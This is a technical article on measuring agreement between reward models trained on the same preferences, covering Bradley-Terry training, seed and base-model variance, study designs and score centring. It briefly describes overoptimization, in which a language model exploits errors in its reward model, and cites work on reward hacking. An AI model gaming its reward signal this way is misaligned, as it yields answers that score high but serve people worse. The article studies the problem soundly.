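# Measuring whether reward models trained on the same preferences agree with each other

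## Why reward models trained on the same preferences can differ

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, a single number that estimates how much people would like the answer. Much of what developers want from a language model, such as a helpful reply or a faithful summary, can't be checked with a formula, but people can usually tell which of two replies is better. Developers therefore collect such choices, fit a reward model to them, and use it to adjust or filter the language model's output so that its answers score highly. Two engineers who follow this procedure with the same choices and settings will generally get different reward models, which rank the answers to some prompts alike and the answers to others differently.

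The modern form of the method dates to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied it to written summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, extended it to the wide range of requests that people send to a chatbot.

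### From choices to scores

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a label that records which one a person preferred. Stiennon and colleagues released about 65,000 such pairs. The InstructGPT team showed each labeler four to nine answers at once and asked for a ranking, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

To turn choices into numbers, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rate sports teams from match results. It gives every item a hidden strength p and sets the chance that item A beats item B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) follows the common practice of writing each strength as the exponential of a score r, so that scores can take any value, positive or negative. For two answers A and B to the same prompt this gives

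P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The difference r(A) − r(B) is the margin. People should choose A half the time when the margin is 0, about 73% of the time when it is 1, and about 88% of the time when it is 2. Christiano and colleagues compare this with the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. They also assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random, because the formula implies that human error approaches zero as the margin grows, whereas people make mistakes at some constant rate.

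Training then searches for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. For each preference pair the loss is

−log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer)),

and the training program lowers its average over all pairs. The loss on a pair is 0.69 when the margin is 0, falls to 0.31 when the preferred answer leads by 1, and rises to 1.31 when it trails by 1. Pairs that the model currently gets wrong therefore pull hardest on the weights.

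This loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. Two reward models could therefore give the same answer very different raw scores, such as 1.5 and −4, and still agree on which answer is better in every comparison.

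### Two ways of using the scores

The simpler use is best-of-n. The language model, here called the policy, produces n answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the policy's weights, and only the order of the scores matters. A larger n means a more extensive search for a high score. Stiennon and colleagues used up to 2,048 summaries per post.

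Reinforcement learning from human feedback changes the policy itself. A training algorithm raises the probability of high-scoring answers and lowers that of the rest, with a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the objective in its usual form. The algorithm maximizes the average, over prompts x and the policy's answers y, of

r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

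Here π(y | x) is the probability that the current policy gives to the answer, π_ref(y | x) is the probability under the starting policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

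Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, since any rescaling that preserves their order leaves the best answer on top. That is true for best-of-n, but under the penalized objective the size of the differences between scores also matters, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models that rank all answers the same way can therefore still lead to different policies.

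Both uses also search for answers with unusually high scores, and an answer can get such a score through an error in the reward model. When Stiennon and colleagues optimized lightly, labelers liked the summaries better. With further optimization the summaries got worse, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preference, a problem called overoptimization. The penalty limits overoptimization but doesn't correct the scores. In the experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), it affected real quality much as stopping the training early did, though the paper used a second reward model to stand in for real quality and warns that the result may depend on the settings. A developer therefore has a practical reason to ask whether a high score comes from the preferences or from an accident of one training run.

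### Randomness in training

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model that can already write passable answers. The developer replaces the last layer, which predicts the next word, with a new one that outputs a single number. The new layer starts with random weights, and the model sees the preference pairs in a random order. The fine-tuning seed is the number that determines both. Reward models often train for a single pass over the data, so the effects of the starting weights and the order have little opportunity to fade.

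Stiennon and colleagues (2020) found that data order and the new layer's starting weights both affected the results, so they trained with 3 to 10 seeds and kept the reward model that did best on held-out comparisons. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) traces the instability in its most seed-sensitive test category to the same kind of randomness, not to hardware. Picking the best seed is sensible engineering, but it hides the variation because readers see only the best run.

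In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten identically configured reward models on roughly 50,000 preference pairs and scored the same benchmark answers with each. The median variance across the ten scores was above 3.8 in all four benchmark categories, a standard deviation of about 2 points. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a 2-point margin means an 88% chance that the higher-scored answer is preferred, compared with 50% when the scores are equal. Since the free constant could account for some of this variance, they also checked the margins between preferred and rejected answers, which varied substantially too.

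Banerjee and colleagues partly trained one full reward model, added nine more scoring layers beside the original one, froze everything underneath, and then trained only the ten scoring layers on a shared stream of preference pairs. The ten models therefore differed only in their scoring layers, and the result cannot show how far ten complete retrainings would diverge, but it is still informative. Fitting a linear layer on fixed features is an easy problem with no local optima where training could get stuck, so with enough training the ten layers should converge wherever the data determine the weights. The remaining differences probably reflect training that stopped early, or directions in which the preference pairs hardly constrain the weights.

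### What the preference pairs leave open

The data do not single out one scoring rule, and the seed only determines which of the many available rules a training run ends up with. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Developers often treat such predictors as interchangeable, but they can behave differently in deployment.

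Suppose that a reward model scores an answer as a × correctness + b × length, and that in every training pair the better answer is one unit more correct and one unit longer. The better answer then outscores the other by a + b in every pair. A model with a = 2 and b = 0 therefore has exactly the same loss as a model with a = 0 and b = 2, and adding more pairs of this kind will not distinguish them. If the more correct answer in a new pair is instead one unit shorter, the first model gives it a margin of +2 and the second a margin of −2. A real reward model has millions or billions of weights, and the features that its training data fail to separate are much harder to list.

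Preference datasets also contain too few comparisons to determine each answer's score separately. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modeling with the public arenas that rank chatbots using the same Bradley-Terry formula. One such arena had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots, so each chatbot took part in over 26,000 on average. An answer in a preference dataset typically appears in one comparison, so N answers come with about N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores from random comparisons requires a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as N log N. A reward model therefore has to generalize from features of the text, most of which it inherits from the underlying language model, and different generalizations can fit the same pairs.

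Noise in the labels also allows reward models to differ. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. Where people split nearly evenly, a single label is nearly random, and training penalizes a reward model little for preferring either response.

Eisenstein and colleagues applied the idea of underspecification to reward models. They found that 25 models with nearly equal accuracy on held-out pairs gave diverging scores to answers chosen by best-of-n selection.

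### Equal accuracy without agreement

Ordinary classifiers show the same effect. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2020) calls it predictive multiplicity and defines it as the ability of a prediction problem to admit competing models that perform almost equally well but make conflicting predictions. The paper's smallest example has 100 data points in four groups of 25, arranged so that no straight-line classifier can get more than three groups right. Four classifiers reach this maximum of 75% accuracy, and each gets a different group wrong. Any two of them conflict on 50 of the 100 points, and the prediction for every point depends on which of the four is chosen.

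Real data can behave similarly. On COMPAS, a dataset about predicting whether defendants will reoffend, Marx and colleagues found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but disagreed with it on more than 17% of individuals. This is a worst case, because they used an optimizer to find the good model that disagreed most with the best one. Two ordinary training runs would usually disagree less. Later work calls all the good models for a dataset its Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event.

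For reward models the arithmetic is short. A preference pair has two possible outcomes, so two models that are both wrong about a pair agree with each other. Their agreement is the share of pairs on which both are right plus the share on which both are wrong. If each model matches the label on a share a of the pairs, and both miss it on a share w, then

agreement = 2a − 1 + 2w.

Accuracy fixes a and leaves w open. With a = 70%, w can lie anywhere from 0 to 30%:

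| How the errors of two 70%-accurate models fall | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the same pair | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| Independently of each other | 49% | 9% | 58% |
| Always on the same pairs | 70% | 30% | 100% |

The 40% floor also follows from Marx and colleagues' proof that two equally accurate models can conflict on at most twice their error rate, here 60% of cases. The floor rises with accuracy, so two models that are 95% accurate must agree on at least 90% of pairs, but reward models are rarely that accurate on human choices between similar answers.

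Stiennon and colleagues trained two reward models, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, on the same labels. On one set of summaries, the models matched the labelers on 65.8% and 70.8% of comparisons, and matched each other on 78.8%. If their errors had been independent, they would have matched each other on about 57%. If the three reported figures describe the same comparisons, both models went against the label on about 21% of them, twice as many as independent errors would produce. In some of those cases, both models had presumably learned the majority view and the label reflected a minority view, since the labelers agreed with each other only 68.6% of the time on these summaries. The two models still disagreed on about one comparison in five, which could not have been worked out from their accuracy alone.

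### Accuracy, reliability and validity

A reward model's accuracy, reliability and validity are easy to confuse. Accuracy is how often the model matches the labels on held-out preference pairs. Reliability is how similar its scores would be if someone trained it again, which can be estimated by comparing retrained copies. Validity is how well its scores track what people actually want from the answers.

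A reward model can have one without the others. A rule that scores summaries by length is perfectly reliable because it gives the same scores every time, but it matched the labelers on only 54.4% of comparisons in Stiennon and colleagues' data. Low agreement does limit accuracy, though. Because w cannot be negative, the formula above implies that two copies that agree on a share g of pairs have an average accuracy of at most (1 + g)/2. For example, copies that agree on 60% of pairs can be at most 80% accurate on average. Poor agreement is therefore evidence against a reward model, even though good agreement does not show that it is accurate.

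High accuracy does not show that a reward model is valid either. The OpenAI paper *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warns that when the same labelers supply the training data and judge the result, a good result shows only that the model fits their judgments, not that those judgments capture what matters. Stiennon and colleagues recount that the labelers liked the summaries from that project, but the researchers thought they were fairly poor. Retraining the reward model on the same labels would not have exposed the problem, since every copy would have learned the same judgments.

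### Reward models as raters

Psychologists and educational researchers have long had to deal with examiners who grade the same essays differently. They study this under the name of inter-rater reliability, and ask how much of the variation in grades comes from the essays and how much from the examiners. Generalizability theory extends the question to several sources of variation at once, such as the examiner, the topic and the day. Both sets of tools carry over if one treats each reward model as a rater and each answer as the thing rated. The idea of comparing several raters is also as old as the method itself. Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble, that is, several reward models whose scores they averaged, and sent people the comparisons on which its members differed most. (In some tasks this selection did worse than choosing comparisons at random.)

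The analogy with examiners is loose because examiners form their standards at least partly on their own, while reward models in a retraining study all learn from the same preference pairs and often start as copies of one base model. Their agreement may therefore reflect mistakes they all picked up from that data or base model. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, point out that classifiers with a common bias do not disagree, so methods that look for disagreement miss the bias. Eisenstein and colleagues likewise found flaws that every member of their ensembles shared.

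A human examiner may grade the same essay differently on a second reading, whereas a trained reward model returns practically the same score each time. The randomness is in how the model was trained, including its pretraining, so the result of an agreement study depends on which of those steps the researcher repeats for each model. Ten scoring layers trained on one frozen base model are much more uniform than ten reward models built from separately pretrained language models, so high agreement in the first group does not predict high agreement in the second.

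## Deciding which sources of variation to test

Anyone who retrains a reward model to check its reliability must first decide what to change between runs. In generalizability theory, a source of variation, such as the fine-tuning seed or the base model, is called a facet. A facet that stays the same in every run cannot cause disagreement between runs, so those runs can't be used to measure its effect.

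Which sources of variation to test depends on the claim the results need to support. A company that has settled on its base model and preference pairs mainly needs to know whether a reward model retrained with the same recipe would rank answers the same way. A researcher who wants to claim that the scores reflect the preferences of a population has to vary much more, including the pairs, the people who labeled them and the base model.

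| Facet | What changes between runs | Question it answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware nondeterminism | Nothing under the developer's control | Does the same program with the same seed produce the same model? | One fine-tuning run per repeat |
| Scoring-layer initialization | The new layer's random starting weights | Do the scores depend on where the layer started? | One fine-tuning run, or much less if the rest of the network stays frozen |
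| Data order | The order of the preference pairs | Does it matter which pairs came early or late? | One fine-tuning run |
| Preference pairs | Which comparisons are in the training set | Would another sample of comparisons lead to the same ranking? | One fine-tuning run, usually without new labels |
| Annotators | Whose choices are in the training set | Would other people's choices lead to the same ranking? | One fine-tuning run, plus records of who labeled what or new labels |
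| Hyperparameters | Settings such as the learning rate | Do the scores depend on settings that could reasonably have been different? | One fine-tuning run per setting |
| Pretraining seed | The base model's starting weights and data sample | Would a rerun of the same pretraining recipe lead to the same ranking? | A complete pretraining run, unless public copies exist |
| Base model | The language model underneath | Do the scores depend on which language model the developer picked? | One fine-tuning run per base model, often with a new search for settings |

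### Hardware and the fine-tuning seed

Computers round the result of every addition, so a long sum depends slightly on the order of its terms. When several GPUs share the work, this order can change from run to run, and the small differences can grow over thousands of training steps. Two runs of the same program with the same seed may therefore produce different reward models.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* compares this effect with that of the fine-tuning seed. The team trained reward models from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small matrices added to them. They tested the models on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark with six categories, where the base model scores 0.290. The table shows the average gain over the base model and its standard deviation (SD), first for five different seeds and then for five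 runs with seed 42.

| Category | Gain, five seeds | SD | Gain, seed 42 five times | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.344 | 0.019 | 0.363 | 0.005 |
| Focus | 0.495 | 0.029 | 0.444 | 0.006 |
| Math | 0.145 | 0.030 | 0.145 | 0.007 |
| Precise instruction following | 0.095 | 0.031 | 0.128 | 0.007 |
| Safety | 0.453 | 0.036 | 0.546 | 0.006 |
| Ties | 0.253 | 0.072 | 0.252 | 0.008 |
| Mean of all six | 0.298 | 0.011 | 0.292 | 0.004 |

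The Ties category, which tests how models handle answers of similar quality, varied most with the seed. Measured by variance, the squared standard deviation, hardware noise accounts for only about 1% of the variation between seeds on Ties and about 13% on the overall mean. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, the true value could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed one. Even so, the seed clearly matters on Ties, where the ranges for the two experiments do not overlap, though they do overlap on the overall mean.

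The Safety scores suggest that a developer who tests only five seeds can underestimate how far a sixth might score from their average. Seed 42 averaged 0.546, which is 2.6 standard deviations above the five-seed average. No value in a sample of five can be more than 1.8 sample standard deviations from the sample's mean, so seed 42 was probably not one of the five, unless some other setting differed between the two experiments.

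Hardware noise can be similar in size to the effect of the seed. The same team also trained policies directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The policies' average benchmark score had a standard deviation of 0.003 across five seeds and 0.004 across five runs with the same seed.

All of these figures describe the spread of benchmark scores, and models with similar or even equal scores can still disagree about individual answers. The overall mean varied less than any single category because gains in one category offset losses in another. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned models from BERT, an older family of language models, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Two models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed gave different predictions on about 8% of the items, although their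 accuracies differed by only 0.1 percentage points. Reward models could therefore disagree a good deal even when the standard deviation of their RewardBench 2 scores is 0.011, and researchers need the score of each answer to find out how much.

Researchers should also check how much disagreement the measurement itself produces. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examines a method that uses a language model's sampled responses to group problems by difficulty. When models were trained with different seeds, their groups had an overlap of 0.751 (the number of shared problems divided by the number in at least one group). When the same model sampled 32 new responses per problem, the overlap was still only 0.798, so about 81% of the apparent disagreement between seeds arose without retraining. Researchers can easily avoid this problem with reward models by having them all score the same fixed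 set of answers. If each model scores newly sampled answers, the sampling noise will look like disagreement.

### Ten scoring layers on one base model

The way to get many reward models with the least compute is to train several scoring layers on one frozen network. Banerjee and colleagues did this with Gemma-2B, a Google language model, and describe the resulting ten models as independently trained. The first complete reward model took 51 hours on four GPUs, and training the ten scoring layers took another 7 hours. Ten complete runs would have taken about 510 hours.

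The variance across the ten scores for an answer ranged from about 3 to 14, with an average above 4 in all four benchmark categories. Margins matter more because they determine which answer wins, but the paper only plots the distribution of their variances and gives no summary figures.

A rough calculation suggests that the scoring layers may have stayed close to their random starting points. The optimizer Banerjee and colleagues used moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate at each step. Their learning rate started at 0.00001 and declined over 2,060 steps, so a weight could move about 0.01 in total. A common default is to draw the starting weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, as Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) did in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*. If Banerjee and colleagues used a similar default, much of the variance they measured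 came from initialization and has little to do with how the preference pairs constrain the scores.

Designers can even choose how much such layers disagree. *ActiveUltraFeedback* uses 20 small scoring networks on a frozen language model to decide which pairs to label. A term in the loss pulls each network toward its own random starting weights, to keep them from all converging on the same solution. Strengthening or weakening that term would change how much the networks disagree, even with the same preference data.

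Banerjee and colleagues trained their ten scoring layers on the same pairs in the same order, so their experiment tests only the effect of the scoring layer's initialization. It does not test the effect of data order or differences in how complete fine-tuning runs change the underlying network.

### Preference pairs, annotators and settings

To test whether the scores depend on the particular pairs in the training set, a researcher can draw a new training set of the same size from the existing one, with replacement. This procedure, called the bootstrap, needs no new labels. Each new set contains about 63% of the original pairs, some of them more than once. When one prompt has several pairs, as in the InstructGPT data, drawing prompts with all their pairs is better, because pairs from one ranking share answers and are far from independent.

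A stricter test is to split the data in half and train one reward model on each half. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Bai and colleagues did this, then optimized a policy against the first model and scored it with the second. The two models' scores diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point. However, each model learns from only half the data, so the two may disagree more than models trained on the full set would.

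The choice of pairs can matter at least as much as the seed. In another experiment, *ActiveUltraFeedback* repeated the selection of pairs five times, keeping the candidate answers and their ratings fixed. The mean gain on RewardBench 2 had a standard deviation of 0.011 with a deterministic selection rule, the same as when only the reward model's training seed changed. It was 0.025 with a rule that involved random sampling, although five runs per rule are too few to establish that the two rules differ.

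Resampling pairs keeps the same group of annotators, so it cannot show whether other people would have produced a different reward model. To test that, the researcher has to resample annotators and include all the pairs each one labeled, which is possible only if the dataset records who made each choice. Many recent datasets have no human annotators. *ActiveUltraFeedback* took its ratings from a single language model, Qwen 3 235B, so the equivalent test would be to replace that model with another.

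Hyperparameters are a less obvious source of variation because developers usually search for good values once and then keep them. *ActiveUltraFeedback* tried three learning rates and three training lengths, and kept the combination with the best mean score on RewardBench 2. A different search could have selected different values. The review *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022) describes an experiment by Reimers and Gurevych in which the choice of search method caused significant variation compared with other sources. For an agreement study, it makes sense to include only settings that do about as well as the best one, because a badly chosen learning rate produces a bad reward model, which we would expect to disagree with a good one.

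Deciding which settings do about as well requires knowing the noise from the seed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek and spent weeks comparing training recipes before they retrained one configuration three times with different seeds. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a wider spread than any effect of data or recipe that they had measured. They give a standard formula for the number of runs per recipe needed for a 90% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% significance level, when the standard deviation between seeds is σ:

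n ≥ 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ]².

With their standard deviation of 4.4 points, detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 runs per recipe. The same formula applies to reward models, although theirs were not reward models. With the standard deviation of 0.011 from *ActiveUltraFeedback*, detecting a difference of 0.02 in the mean RewardBench 2 score takes 7 runs per recipe, and detecting a difference of 0.01 takes 26. Many of the small gaps between reward models on public leaderboards could therefore be seed noise.

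### Pretraining seed and base model

Changing the pretraining seed shows whether the scores depend on chance differences in how the underlying language model was pretrained. Few groups can afford to pretrain a large language model several times, but some have published smaller models pretrained with different seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues released T5 models from five pretraining seeds, with up to 3 billion parameters. They used these to build 25 reward models per task and size. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides models from ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

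The *PolyPythias* models had similar accuracy across seeds, and only two of the 50 runs stood out as abnormal. Their answers to multiple-choice questions still differed considerably. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. On two science question sets, kappa was about 0.7 early in training, when the models were much less accurate, and later settled at about 0.5. The early agreement was possibly higher because all the runs had first learned the same crude word statistics. Higher agreement is therefore not always a sign of better models.

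Reward models can differ because the language models they start from differed before any fine-tuning on preferences. Zhong and colleagues show how much of this variation can remain after fine-tuning. They pretrained BERT models of five sizes with ten seeds each and fine-tuned each model five times. At the largest size, two models with the same pretraining seed gave different predictions on 8.6% of items, and two with different pretraining seeds did so on 10.1%. At the smallest size, the figures were 7.2% and 10.7%. Most of the disagreement was present even when the pretraining seed was the same, at least on a classification task with test items similar to the training data.

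Using a different base model changes much more at once, including the pretraining data, the architecture and often the size. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading public reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They wrote many versions of a prompt asking for the greatest thing in one word, and recorded how each model ranked possible answers. Models based on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", relatively higher, while models based on Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The word probabilities of the underlying language models showed the same difference, even before instruction tuning.

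Public reward models also differ in their training data and methods, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, using the same preference pairs and settings for both. With about 77,000 pairs, the difference between the two models was largest at the start of training, narrowed over roughly the first third, and then remained stable. In runs using 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, more data reduced the final difference, but mitigating it took about 100,000 pairs or more. Even that amount did not eliminate the difference for a third base model, Qwen, which leaned toward relationship words more strongly than Gemma did.

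Each condition in these controlled experiments appears to have been run only once, with a fixed seed, so the difference cannot be compared with seed noise. However, the ten public models show the same pattern, so the seed is unlikely to explain it. One-word answers to a question about values are also far from the typical use of a reward model. Ordinary preference pairs contain little information about such a question, so the answers depend heavily on what the base model already favors. Two base models may agree much better on which of two summaries is more accurate. Still, the experiments are a concrete example of reward models inheriting a bias from their base model.

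### Crossed and nested designs

A study that changes more than one facet also needs a plan for combining them. In a crossed design, every version of one facet occurs with every version of another:

| | Data order 1 | Data order 2 | Data order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initialization 1 | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
| Initialization 2 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Model 6 |

The rows show the effect of initialization, and the columns show the effect of data order. The table also shows whether an initialization that does well with one data order does well with the others.

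Dodge and colleagues used this design with 25 initializations and 25 data orders, fine-tuning BERT 625 times on each of three small datasets. They concluded that the two sources contribute about equally to the variation in performance, though their results also show that neither contributes much by itself. On a dataset of paraphrases, the standard deviation was 0.061 over all runs, and it averaged 0.058 among runs with the same initialization and 0.059 among runs with the same data order. Most of the variation therefore came from particular combinations of the two, or from hardware noise, which the design cannot separate because each combination ran only once. Some of those runs failed outright, and on a fourth dataset with 67,000 examples the standard deviation was only 0.0028, so the size of the effect may not carry over to reward models with large training sets. For most purposes, varying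 both sources with a single seed is enough.

In a nested design, each version of one facet has its own versions of another:

| Pretraining seed A | Pretraining seed B |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed 1: Model 1 | Fine-tuning seed 4: Model 4 |
| Fine-tuning seed 2: Model 2 | Fine-tuning seed 5: Model 5 |
| Fine-tuning seed 3: Model 3 | Fine-tuning seed 6: Model 6 |

Nesting suits facets whose levels have no common meaning across groups. For example, the same starting weights for a scoring layer have unrelated effects on two separately pretrained networks, because the weights multiply different features. Using the same seed number on both would make the design look crossed without making the runs comparable. A bootstrap sample of preference pairs, however, contains the same pairs whatever the base model, so a researcher can cross bootstrap samples with base models. Whichever training design is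 used, all the models should score all the test answers, which crosses models with answers. The researcher can then divide the variation in scores into variance components, one for each facet or combination that the design can separate.

A third option is to change everything at once in every run. This measures the total variation but cannot show where it comes from. To estimate how well a method performs, the ideal procedure would repeat the whole pipeline for every run, including the hyperparameter search. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) found that a procedure needing only about 1/51 of the computing power came closer to this ideal when it randomized more sources of variation. If a developer only wants to know how far a single reward model can be trusted, changing everything at once may be the best use of a limited number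 of runs.

### Minimum designs for a small and a large budget

No published study establishes how many runs an agreement study needs, so the following numbers are a matter of judgment.

With a small budget, a developer should train seven complete reward models on the same preference pairs. Six of them use two base models from different families, with three fine-tuning seeds each. This gives six comparisons within a base model and nine between base models, enough to notice if the choice of base model matters much more than the seed. The seventh run repeats one of the six with the same seed to check for hardware noise. Banerjee and colleagues needed 51 hours to train one reward model with 2 billion parameters. At that rate, the seven runs would take about 15 days on four GPUs. If that is too much compute, training smaller reward models is a better way to reduce it than training only scoring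 layers on a frozen network. Zhong and colleagues found that disagreement between fine-tuning seeds changed only modestly with model size.

With a large budget, the researcher can separate more facets:

- Cross three base models with four resampled training sets, and train three fine-tuning seeds for each combination. This takes 36 runs. The resampling should draw whole annotators if the dataset identifies them and whole prompts otherwise.
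- Repeat one run on each base model with the same seed, for another 3 runs.
- Fine-tune language models from five pretraining seeds three times each, for another 15 runs. The public T5 models make this possible without any new pretraining.

The researcher should search for good hyperparameters separately on each base model before starting these 54 runs. Identical settings may suit one base model better than another, and the disagreement would then partly reflect poor training. In both designs, the researcher needs to save every model's score for every answer, because benchmark totals cannot show which answers the models disagree about.

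## Making scores comparable and choosing an agreement statistic

Correlating two reward models' raw scores across all answers can be badly misleading, because Bradley-Terry training does not determine the overall level of a model's scores for each prompt.

### The free constant for each prompt

Because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on margins, a reward model r fits the preference pairs equally well if all its scores for a prompt x shift by a constant C(x):

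r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x).

Raw scores from different models are not comparable. Even within one model, an answer that scores 5 is not necessarily better than an answer to a different prompt that scores 2. A rule such as "reject every answer that scores below 0" has the same problem.

### Removing offsets and matching scales

The simplest remedy is to compare margins instead of scores. A prompt with n answers has n(n − 1)/2 margins, but they are not independent, because the margin of A over C is the margin of A over B plus the margin of B over C.

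Centring works equally well and keeps one number per answer. For each prompt, the researcher subtracts the model's average score over the n test answers:

centred score of answer i = r(x, yᵢ) − [r(x, y₁) + … + r(x, yₙ)] / n.

Subtracting a model's average score for each prompt removes the per-prompt constant and leaves the margins between answers unchanged. The average must cover the same answers for every model, but these can be separate reference answers rather than the ones being compared. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) uses twelve generated reference answers per prompt for one dataset.

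Developers can also deal with the constant during training. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty to the loss on each preference pair:

0.01 × [r(preferred answer) + r(rejected answer)]².

For a given margin, the penalty is smallest when the two scores are equally far from zero, such as 0.5 and −0.5 for a margin of 1. It therefore fixes the constant without favoring any particular margin. They needed this because they combined several models' scores by taking the median or the minimum. If one model's scores for a prompt are all 10 points lower than the other models' scores, the minimum is almost always that model's score, and the other models don't affect which answer wins. An average does not have this problem, since the constants shift it by the same amount for every answer.

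*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar option in TRL, a software library for training language models. This option penalizes average scores that differ from zero. Neither penalty guarantees that two models will have the same average on new answers, so centring the test scores is still worthwhile.

Scores can also differ in scale. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put scores on a common scale by subtracting a mean μ from each model's scores and dividing by a spread τ, both estimated on separate data. They note that this doesn't remove offsets that vary from prompt to prompt, because each model has only one μ. A researcher should therefore centre each model's scores within each prompt, then divide all of that model's centred scores by their overall standard deviation.

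Rescaling each prompt separately is riskier. For one of its measures, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) sets the lowest score for each prompt to 0 and the highest to 1. In an agreement study, this would give a prompt on which a model's scores barely differ as much weight as one on which they differ widely. Rescaling once per model still discards the overall size of its margins, which matters in reinforcement learning, so the ratio of the two models' standard deviations is worth reporting separately.

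### Agreement across prompts and within them

Offsets can make two models look similar when they disagree about every choice. Suppose that two models score two answers to each of three prompts:

| Prompt | Model 1: A, B | Model 2: A, B | Model 1 picks | Model 2 picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 9 | 9, 10 | A | B |
| 2 | 5, 4 | 4, 5 | A | B |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | A | B |

The correlation over all six answers is 0.96, even though the two models score a different answer highest on every prompt. The correlation is high because both models have the same average scores for the three prompts (9.5, 4.5 and 0.5), and these differences between prompts make up 98% of the variance in each model's scores. When the scores are centred within each prompt, model 1 gives every A 0.5 and every B −0.5, and model 2 does the reverse, so the correlation is −1.

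When every prompt has the same number of answers, the overall correlation splits exactly into two parts:

r(overall) = √(b₁b₂) × r(between) + √(w₁w₂) × r(within).

Here b₁ and b₂ are the shares of each model's variance that lie between prompts, and w₁ and w₂ are the shares within prompts. r(between) is the correlation of the prompt averages, and r(within) is the correlation of the centred scores. In the example, 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−1) gives 0.96.

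*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found a milder version of this gap in real data. The data covered 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each prompt. GPT-5, acting as the judge, scored each answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores supplied with the data. The correlation was 0.47 across all answers but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the judge's highest-scored answer achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. The judge identified the best of the four answers on 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for random guessing.

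Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. By the formula above, agreement within prompts contributed only about 0.06 to the overall correlation of 0.47. A judge that ordered the answers to each prompt at random could still have reached a correlation of about 0.41.

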